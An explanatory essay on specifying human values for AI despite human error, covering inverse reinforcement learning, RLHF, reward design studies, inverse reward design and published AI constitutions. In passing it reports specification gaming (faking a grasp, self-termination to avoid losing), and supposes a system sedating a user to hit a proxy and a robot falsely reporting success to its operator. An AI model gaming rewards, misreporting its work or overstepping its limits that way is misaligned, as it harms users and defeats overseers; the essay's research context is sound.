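# Specifying human values for machines when people make mistakes and act on emotion

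## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Specifying human values for a machine means giving it an account of what people care about that is exact enough to act on. This is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Designers can write the account themselves, as a formula or a list of principles, or have the machine infer it from what people do, say and approve of, which researchers call *value learning*. Both methods rely on people, who misjudge, give in to impulses, contradict themselves and feel differently from hour to hour. A machine that treats everything they do as a sign of what they value will learn their mistakes too, so it needs a way to identify which behaviour is mistaken.

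More computing power does not remove this difficulty. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* treats the problem as one of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system, even if we had infinite computing power or could ask a human any number of questions. Human error still matters in that case, because unlimited observation of a person's choices does not by itself distinguish what they value from what they get wrong.

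### A late night

A person means to be asleep by eleven but watches videos on her phone until one. In the morning she is tired and annoyed with herself, and she does the same the next night. Software on the phone has a record of all this and can remind her of the time, dim the screen or queue up another video. What should the software conclude she values?

Several explanations fit the record. She may care more about the videos than about sleep, and never have meant to follow the plan. She may care about sleep but fail to act on it. Or she may care about both and have chosen a balance she would still defend the next day. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Davey (2018) points out that people value eight hours of sleep but regularly get less because they also value their work, children and relationships. A parent who sits up with a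 sick child, for example, has made no mistake. Evans gives the example of someone who promised to clean the house but cannot resist a party, and asks, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?"

The case needs some distinctions. Her *choice* is what she did, and it is all that the phone records directly. A *preference* is her ranking of one option over another, and hers changes during the day: at noon she ranks sleep above videos, at eleven videos above sleep. A *value* is something she cares about and would stand by on reflection, such as her health, or an hour to herself after work. (Accounts of what reflection requires differ, and the differences matter later.)

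If she misreads the clock one night and stays up by accident, that is a *random slip*. On another night she may fall asleep on the sofa at ten, and over a few months such slips roughly cancel out. A *bias* leans in one direction. If at eleven she always gives the pleasure of the next video more weight than tomorrow's tiredness, a hundred nights of data will contain the same error and make it look like a settled taste. A *passing emotion* may lead her to watch videos on one night only, to calm down after a quarrel at work. The feeling may have distorted her judgement, though it may also be good evidence that the quarrel mattered to her.

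Predicting what people do is not enough to establish what they value. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Similarly, software that predicts a one o'clock bedtime will be right on most nights, whether or not the person wants to stay up that late.

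A rule that always counts the earlier preference, or always the later one, does not help either. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), which presents an economic model of how people gather information before a decision, suggests judging a person's welfare by their original preferences if temptation changed them. If illness or parenthood changed them, the new preferences seem the better standard. The phone would record the same reversal in both cases.

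### Writing values down, and inferring them instead

In most AI work, people have written down an objective and the machine has found the actions that best achieve it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the standard model. It works for chess, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* Russell argues that there is very little chance of stating our real-world objectives completely and correctly. Even in the bedtime case, a rule that awards a point for every night asleep by eleven also penalises the night with the sick child, and whoever wrote the rule would have to think of that exception and all the others.

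The idea of inferring an objective from behaviour is older than the worry about AI. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces it to Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control, which recovers an objective from optimal behaviour. In 1998 Russell posed the problem for learning agents and called it *inverse reinforcement learning*. The task is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. They wanted to recover the reward function rather than simply copy the behaviour because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes them, the reward function is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. For example, a machine that knows what a driver is after can plan a new route instead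 of repeating the driver's.

Driving was an early application of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng observed that it may be hard to specify exactly how a driver should balance everything that matters on the road, and proposed learning the trade-off from an expert's demonstration. These methods were developed to learn from people who are good at the task. A person who means to go to bed but is still watching videos at half past twelve is demonstrating that task badly.

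Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, applied the approach to human values in general. He noted that nobody can write by hand a formal criterion for recognising a cat in a video, yet people can train a system to recognise cats, and he suggested that a similarly indirect method might work for values. He considered training systems on outcomes that people have labelled good or bad, and also building systems that model their operator and extract the operator's preferences from that model, as in inverse reinforcement learning. He was not satisfied with inverse reinforcement learning. If an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding, the system could abandon the friend, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer. An operator who believed the report might prefer what she *observes*, though she would be horrified by the facts. Soares added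 that human preferences are often contradictory, and that extracting them safely from a model of a human is difficult.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) made inference the basis of a general design for AI with three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The third principle relies heavily on behaviour that people often regret. Russell recognises this problem. He cites extensions of the scheme to imperfectly rational people and to people who do not know their own preferences, and he lists changing preferences among the open problems.

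The problem remains open in 2026. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they know of no proposal that addresses value learning as a whole. Their method starts from a list of named values and learns what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it. They tested it in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of route choice on a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

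### From rewards to behaviour and back

The mathematics starts from a simple picture, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in 2007. The world is always in some state, and the agent's action influences which state comes next. A *reward function* R gives each state a number. A *policy* π names an action for each state ("if it is eleven and the phone is in hand, put it down"). The worth of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

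V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γ R(s₁) + γ² R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the agent passes through, E is the average over chance, and the discount factor γ is at least zero and less than one. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best π given R, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for R given the observed behaviour. An agent that follows this formula discounts every step of delay by the same factor, so it never drops a plan merely because a pleasure has come closer. The person with the phone does drop her plan for that reason, so the basic model does not describe her.

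Observed behaviour rarely points to a single reward function, and Ramachandran and Amir therefore asked for a probability over all the candidates. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(R) is the *prior*, the machine's estimate before it has seen anything. P(behaviour | R) is the probability that a person with reward function R would behave in the observed way, and human error enters the calculation through this term. To calculate this probability, the machine needs a theory of how people get from what they want to what they do, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out. If that theory is wrong, the inferred values can be wrong too, however much data there is.

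The usual theory is the *noisy-rational* or Boltzmann-rational model, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(choice c) ∝ exp(β × r(c))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one justification for the exponential form, which is that it has the maximum entropy, and so assumes the least, for a person who settles, on average, for a result within some margin of the best.

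Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that sleep by eleven is worth one point more to her than the videos or one point less, and sets β to 1. The model then predicts that a person who values sleep more would watch videos on 27% of nights, and a person who values videos more on 73%. One late night therefore raises the probability that she values the videos more from 50% to 73%. After five late nights in a row, the odds that she does are about 148 to 1, and the calculation leaves out her regret on all five mornings.

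The choice of β matters a great deal. At a β of 3, a single late night already gives odds of 20 to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that a machine does better when it infers β than when it assumes a value, even under several systematic biases. In the bedtime example, though, a lower β only slows the drift, because each late night still counts in favour of the videos at any β above zero. If the machine estimated β from those same five nights, their regularity would suggest someone who chooses carefully and loves videos.

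Other evidence may suggest the opposite. Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula covers much more than demonstrations. A person who corrects a robot's arm, switches the robot off or has lined up the shoes by the door has also chosen among options and so revealed something about the reward. By that reasoning, she also made choices when she set an alarm for half past ten and installed an app blocker at lunch. The machine must also guess what she was choosing between. At eleven she may have decided a dozen times whether to watch one more video, without ever choosing between going to bed then and going to bed at one. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine can get such unstated options wrong and so infer the reward less accurately.

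### Comparisons and ratings

Instead of watching people act, developers can show them two things and ask which is better. The standard model of the answers is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the two rewards are equal, each option wins half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is three points higher, 95%. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, this is the exponential choice model with only two options. It therefore makes the same assumption about error: people sometimes pick the worse option, more often when the two rewards are close, but never because of a consistent bias.

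*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, applies this to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its usual form has three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers that people have written. They then have raters compare pairs of answers to the same request, and fit a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer a score r, so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities match the raters' picks as closely as possible. In the last stage reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from where it started:

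maximise: average r(answer) − λ × (distance from the first-stage model)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that at half past eleven the person with the phone asks a chatbot to recommend a new series. One answer recommends three series, while another recommends one and mentions that she had wanted an early night. A rater who has never met her picks the answer that seems better, and the reward model learns to predict such picks. The data doesn't include whether she would have agreed the next morning.

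### What "reliably" could mean

"Reliably" has at least three meanings in claims that a machine can learn values reliably, and success in one sense does not imply success in another.

It can mean that the machine is right on average, over many nights or many people. Random slips don't prevent this, because they cancel out, but biases do. An average over people can also be wrong for almost everyone in a minority, such as people who work night shifts.

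Under a stricter reading, the machine must be right in situations unlike those it learned from. People care about much more than their actions can show, so the machine has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem and argues that it can be solved because human values have a rational structure that lets a machine infer some of them from others. Soares illustrates the danger with an old machine learning parable about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden in woodland. It did very well on photographs held back from its training but failed on new ones, because the pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny day, and the program had learned to measure brightness. Similarly, software trained only on ordinary weekday evenings could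 pass every test on other weekday evenings and still misjudge what a person wants the night before an operation.

In the most demanding sense, the learned values must stay right when a powerful system optimises hard for them. Any learned reward equals the true reward plus some error. A system that searches widely for the highest score tends to select options whose scores are inflated by large errors, so an estimate that is accurate for nearly all ordinary evenings can be badly wrong about the option the system selects. Soares calls these cases unforeseen maximums. Suppose the software has learned to score an evening by whether she is lying still with her eyes shut at eleven. That score would do little harm in a reminder app, but a system that also controlled her medication could maximise it by giving her a sedative.

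## Writing values down as reward functions and principles

In the sedative example, the designer turned the goal of restful nights into a test that a sedative could pass. Researchers use the term specification gaming for cases where a system exploits a loophole in its objective at the expense of the intended outcome. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to misspecification of the intended task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. *Law Informs Code* (2022) gives two examples. One system learned to appear to grasp a ball, because the appearance was enough to earn the reward. Another killed itself at the end of a game's first level to avoid losing in the second. Experienced researchers designed the first system's training and did not foresee the problem, though it looks simple to fix in hindsight.

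### When the objective leaves something out

A more careful designer would avoid some of these loopholes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer whose only failing is that she can't list everything she cares about. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute, so once the constraint binds, more of one attribute means less of another. The designer can name only J attributes, fewer than L, and gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on those alone. The robot keeps raising the proxy as long as the constraint allows.

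If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to improve a named attribute and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. The designer's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. She includes only the first two in the system's objective because the others are hard to measure. The table works through one possible run, in which the system gives up diversity and well-being at an equal rate.

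| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the optimisation run helps the designer, but the second half leaves her worse off than at the start, even though the proxy rises throughout. An incomplete objective can therefore work well with a weak optimiser and fail with a stronger one.

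Here the loss stops at 14.1, because pushing diversity below zero would free no further resources. For the general model, however, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually drives utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer listed, if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold where each further gain in an attribute matters less or takes more resources than the last. Where it fails, a robot could pursue some incomplete objective indefinitely without causing an unlimited loss of utility.

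They also examine remedies. If the robot could hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in the proxy would be a real gain, but it would have to avoid disturbing a large set of things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can watch the robot and replace its objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing, if it changes the world slowly compared with her reactions, and if she always names the attributes that matter most to her at that moment, relative to the resources they require. In the example, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when she should stop. The guarantee depends on her noticing what matters, because the model assumes that she knows her own utility at every step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work.

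### What experts do when they write a reward

Designers also make mistakes about things they do include. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, as they wrote reward functions for a small simulated world. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants had an hour, and those whose agents ranked in the top ten received a bonus. They had to choose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

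The goal was explicit, and a reward function that gave one point for each step without hunger and zero otherwise would have encoded it correctly. But 53% of participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the best policy under their function did worse at the goal than the best policy under the correct one. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

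One participant thought it best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, which got a reward of 1, and worst to be both, which got −1. Being free of thirst seemed better than being free of hunger, so hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. This is a sensible ranking of how good each condition is to be in, but the learning algorithm adds rewards up over time. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the smaller grid. A round trip earns about 2.7 points on the way to the food, 10 while eating before thirst returns, and −9 on the way back, or roughly 0.13 a step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way there. Standing at the water and drinking earns 0.3 a step, so the best policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat.

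Of the 30 experts, 83% ranked the goodness of states in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Because so many made the same mistake, averaging their answers would not remove it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a related result for rewards that a machine learns from human judgements. People might judge a state by what it leads to, for example by valuing being near water because it makes eating possible. Standard reward learning then recovers a mixture of the state's true reward and the value of what it leads to. In the paper's example, even a slight mixture produces severe misalignment.

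Another problem was that participants used trial and error to tune their reward functions to the software they were using. Booth and colleagues tested every reward function that participants had tried, including those they didn't submit, with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a version that did much better under at least one of the algorithms. In a separate experiment with simulated training runs, one reward function did well when the discount factor was 0.8 and badly when it was 0.99.

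The study used one toy world, and many of its participants were students. Real tasks are probably harder to specify, because this one came with an agreed measure of success. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that such a measure is often difficult to state.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers are fallible, a machine should perhaps not take their formula literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants. Their example is a robot whose designer, Alice, expects it to meet grass and dirt. Her reward function favours dirt and ignores lava, because she never thought of lava. Her formula is therefore good evidence about grass and no evidence about lava, and a robot that knows where she tested the formula can work this out. The method assumes that a designer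 is likely to write a reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the setting she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by following the written one in that setting)

Inverse reward design applies the noisy-rational model to writing a formula. In the earlier bedtime example, a mother writes a rule during an ordinary fortnight that gives one point for every night she is asleep by eleven. The only alternative she considered was a rule rewarding late nights. The software weighs three hypotheses about what she wants: early nights always, early nights unless her child is ill, and late nights. Over the 14 nights, following her rule earns 14 points under each of the first two hypotheses and nothing under the third. With β at 1, her choice of rule counts against the late-night hypothesis by a factor of about 1.2 million. It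 doesn't distinguish between the first two, because nobody was ill that fortnight. If the child falls ill on the fifteenth night, software that took the rule literally would send the mother to bed, while software using inverse reward design would treat what she wants as uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handled that uncertainty by having their simulated robot pick the route that looked best under the worst plausible reward. This cautious robot avoided lava that a robot taking the stated reward literally drove into, even when the cautious robot had no label for lava and only raw sensor readings. It did less well when the designer had defined the reward through a classifier that recognised only the familiar terrains. Such a robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would be better to use the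 uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

The grid study partly supports inverse reward design. Reward functions that worked in the easy layouts often failed in the hard ones, which Booth and colleagues take as evidence that a written reward is an observation about the designer's intent. But five of the 30 participants wrote functions that failed even in the easy layouts. *Inverse Reward Design* assumes that the designer does approximately well in the setting she considered and that her errors are independent of one another. It leaves systematic errors for later work, and ranking states by their goodness is one such error. The follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), also assumes that the designer knows the true reward function "implicitly". That is plausible in the example of Alice and the lava, but less plausible for someone whose wants change within a day.

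### Asking about what the teacher missed

Recent work has developed the idea of follow-up questions, mostly for robots that learn a reward from demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. She may not mind about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think of it. Their model gives each feature i of a movement both a weight θᵢ, for how much she cares about it, and an attention level βᵢ:

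P(movement) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ )

Here φᵢ is the amount of feature i in the movement, such as its distance from the laptop. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour. If that product is zero, we cannot tell from the demonstrations whether she was indifferent or inattentive.

The robot therefore looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if she had been attending to them. A language model first removes features unrelated to the task. The robot then says that it is uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, these extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the best and worst movements. The learned reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when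 it first showed what it had learned so far. The gains were small and depended partly on a weighting that counts each demonstration only for the features the person was presumably attending to. Still, the comparison suggests that more demonstrations from the same distracted person do not always improve the learned reward.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons, so the person only has to say which of two movements she prefers. The robot keeps what it learned about the features she taught well and discards its conclusions about those she neglected, so its questions focus on the neglected features. In simulations across 20 set-ups, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, and the largest gain was 30.8%. In a study with 12 people, both starting from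 what the robot had kept and explaining to participants what to look at improved the result, and the explanation also reduced the effort they reported.

However, in the simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of using explanations to direct attention peaked after a few questions and then declined. A simulated person who thinks only about the laptop doesn't reveal how much it matters compared with the cup. Similarly, one human participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

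Participants in both user studies were told in advance what to care about: the upright cup, the low path above the table, the laptop and the people nearby. The studies therefore measured how well people convey an objective they were given, not whether people know what they want. The robot also asks only about candidate features already on its list. If the cat's tail is not on the list, the robot will not ask about it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies to whatever is missing.

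### Principles in ordinary language

Developers of language models can specify values in sentences instead of numbers. A sentence such as "look after the user's well-being" covers cases its author never imagined, which no list of attributes can do. Two AI companies have published long documents describing in ordinary language how their models should behave.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) succeeds a plain list of principles. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the new text is meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do, so it relies on the model's judgement in cases a list wouldn't cover. Anthropic uses it directly in training. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025, and that Anthropic's Amanda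 Askell confirmed the company had used the document in training. The published version runs to more than 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and they credit several Claude models among the contributors. Some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the document.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) starts from three goals: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. It acknowledges that these can conflict. The third goal shows that a statement of values can include its writer's interests as well as those of the people it is for.

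OpenAI handles conflicts with what it calls a chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions may come from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models or from users, and that each instruction and each policy in the document has an authority level that determines its priority. Where instructions are incomplete, the model should fill in the details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy, leaving the unlisted attributes alone, and it is still hard to know what those attributes are.

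Ranking instructions by their source works best when different people disagree, but in the bedtime case one person disagrees with herself. At noon she tells the chatbot not to recommend any series after half past ten, and at half past eleven she asks for one. Both instructions come from the user, so ranking by source cannot decide between them. A rule that the latest instruction wins would favour the request she makes when she is tired. A chatbot that used its judgement might sensibly ask whether she still wants the early night, but it would then be deciding for itself which request expresses her values.

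Worked examples can help to settle what a principle means if they are hard enough. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a critique of an earlier version of the Model Spec, argues that the spec's biggest general flaw is that its examples often come from the "most convenient world", where circumstances happen to make the right answer easy. Many of the rewards in the grid study likewise worked only in the easy layouts.

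### Fallible authors and open words

Written principles avoid part of the problem of human error, since nobody has to infer values from what people do. People can write them when calm, reread the text a week later and show it to critics, so passing moods and random slips affect it less than they would affect a record of behaviour. Publishing the text also lets outsiders find mistakes that would be hard to find in a reward model's millions of parameters.

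Errors that the authors share are much harder to remove this way. The experts in the grid study also worked deliberately, with a clear goal and money at stake, and most of them reasoned about rewards in the same mistaken way. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* quotes a passage from Anthropic's document in which the company expects that parts of its thinking will "later look misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". Anthropic intends to revise the text as its understanding improves. OpenAI acknowledges in its document that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, so even a sound principle may fail to shape a model's behaviour.

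Written principles also leave room for interpretation that numerical rewards do not. *Law Informs Code* cites researchers who concluded from an experiment that even fairly narrow and straightforward rules can be "problematically indeterminate in practice". Two careful readers could both accept the instruction to support a user's well-being and respect her choices, and still disagree about whether to recommend a series at half past eleven. When a language model resolves the disagreement, its interpretation becomes part of the specification. How it handles exceptions that the writers forgot to include then depends on what it absorbed from human text and ratings, which contain errors of their own, and on whether it understands the words as people do.

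Revision can correct both kinds of mistake once someone has noticed them, so it matters who can notice and object. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* proposes that Anthropic commit to consulting at least Askell and the latest version of Claude Opus about every change, and to saying so publicly if it overrides either of them. Claude Opus would then be reviewing a text from which it had partly learned its values.

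## Inferring values from choices with a model of human error

People can revise written principles but not a record of past choices, so a machine that learns values from choices has to account for the errors in them. The noisy-rational model accounts only for random errors. When a person consistently errs in one direction, the model can even rank two values in the wrong order.

### A worked failure

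Suppose that the person with the phone values an evening of videos at 1 and a good night's sleep at 2, but gives any benefit that isn't immediate only 0.4 of its weight. At eleven the videos count in full. Sleep pays off tomorrow, so it counts for 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. She also slips at random, with β at 5:

P(videos at eleven) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (1 − 0.8))) ≈ 73%

An observer who assumes that her only errors are random slips infers her values from the 73%. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, and dividing by β gives 0.2. The observer concludes that she values the videos 0.2 more than sleep, though she actually values sleep 1 more than the videos.

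Now suppose the phone also asks her each day whether to lock the video app on the following night. Both benefits then lie in the future, so the videos count for 0.4 and sleep for 0.8:

P(videos, a day ahead) = 1 / (1 + exp(5 × (0.8 − 0.4))) ≈ 12%

No single pair of values with random slips can produce both rates. If the observer still fits one pair, the estimate depends on the mix of choices the phone recorded. With equal numbers of day-ahead and late-night choices, the estimated value of sleep is 0.06 higher than that of the videos. With ten late-night choices for every day-ahead one, the videos are valued 0.15 higher than sleep.

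An observer whose model includes a multiplier k for delayed benefits does better. The 12% implies that k × (sleep − videos) = 0.4, and since k is positive, sleep must be worth more than videos. How much more depends on k, which the observer doesn't know. The difference is 1 if k is 0.4, and 0.57 if k is 0.7. The observer is also still assuming that the multiplier is an error rather than part of what she values, which her choices alone cannot establish.

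### Preferences, beliefs and biases together

In 2015 Evans and colleagues built an observer of this kind that also allows for false beliefs. It infers someone's preferences from the path they take across a small grid of streets to one of several restaurants. In place of a single multiplier, they used *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a benefit d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the person prefers $100 today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first counts for $3.44 and the second for $3.23. By the thirtieth day, they will prefer the $100.

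Only some people foresee such a flip. Alice, whom Evans and colleagues call "naive", takes the shortest route to the Vegetarian Cafe, but it leads past a donut store and she eats there instead. Beth, whom they call "sophisticated", has similar tastes but expects that she would give in if she passed the store, so she takes a longer route that avoids it.

The program uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each combination of tastes, beliefs, discount rate, planner type and amount of random noise, given the observed path. Unless Alice is very erratic or misinformed, her path implies that she values the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the store. In another example, someone goes to the donut store twice and takes the long way to the cafe once. A model without time-inconsistency infers that this person prefers donuts and can explain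 the cafe visit only as noise. The full model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so an even split is still possible. The evidence was clearer when 120 people first saw the person walk to the cafe twice. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the next trip. Without this background, other participants more often wrote that the person had a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut store was open, or liked one place more. The model's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs.

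Such a test shows that the program draws much the same conclusions from behaviour as people do, but people can misread each other too. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a standard other than human judgement. Their method also accounts only for the errors that its designers have listed.

### Learning the bias instead of naming it

A wrong list of human biases can lead a machine to do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. An observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine that acted on this conclusion could delete the draft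 so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They used a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. An unlimitedly flexible planner could fit any behaviour to any reward function, so they had to add assumptions. Both of their methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and each adds a further assumption of its own.

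One method assumes that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The researchers train a network to predict the person's behaviour from those rewards. They then freeze the network and search for the rewards that would explain the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks.

The alternative is to assume that the person plans almost optimally. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and training then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's choices. Without this starting point, a machine that pursued the inferred rewards earned about zero on average.

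The test used simulated people on random grids. Some were optimal planners, while others were naive or sophisticated discounters, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The test included each type with and without random noise. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. The table averages the published figures for each group.

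| Observer's model of the person | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on an optimal planner | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained on a noisy-rational planner | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on the person, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Exact planning algorithm, near-optimal person assumed | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

The method that assumed near-optimal planning averaged 85% or 86%, depending on a detail of the training. Learning the bias therefore gained between 5 and 10 points over the better of the two standard assumptions. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact algorithm reached 98.1% and the learned planners about 87%.

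That conclusion fits the people without noise, but for noisy people, surely the more realistic case, the exact algorithm did far worse than the learned planner. The comparison did not include an exact algorithm that also allowed for noise, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap such an algorithm would have closed.

Both methods rely heavily on the assumption that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. Shah said in an interview with Daniel Filan that he could not state this assumption formally. In practice it meant using one network for all the tasks, since networks tend towards simple solutions. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have different biases in different tasks. A measure of the woman's impatience in choices about money might therefore not apply to her choices about videos and sleep.

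Tasks with known rewards are hard to find as well. Filan suggested lottery tickets, an idea from experimental economics, because two tickets are exactly twice as good as one for anyone who follows expected utility theory. This works only if people treat probabilities rationally, but misjudging probabilities is one of the biases Shah and colleagues wanted to learn.

Shah told Filan that he had since come to see the noisy-rational model as a reasonable default, though it would probably still converge on the wrong values when people make systematic mistakes.

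### Errors that reveal values

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) made clearer how much a better model of human error could help. The researchers started from the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning, which sets the value of a state to the reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of the state that follows. They changed one part of this rule at a time to create simulated people with different flaws. Some, for example, overestimated their control over events, while others looked only a few steps ahead or cared only about the best moment of an experience. An observer then inferred each simulated person's reward function from their behaviour.

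When the observer knew the exact flaw, it often learned more from the flawed person than from a perfectly rational one. In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic, and the observer considers four reward functions that differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges much the same way under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead and cares enough about speed goes off the road to overtake the car in front. The observer gains about one bit of information from watching the three-step driver, roughly enough to rule out two of the four reward functions.

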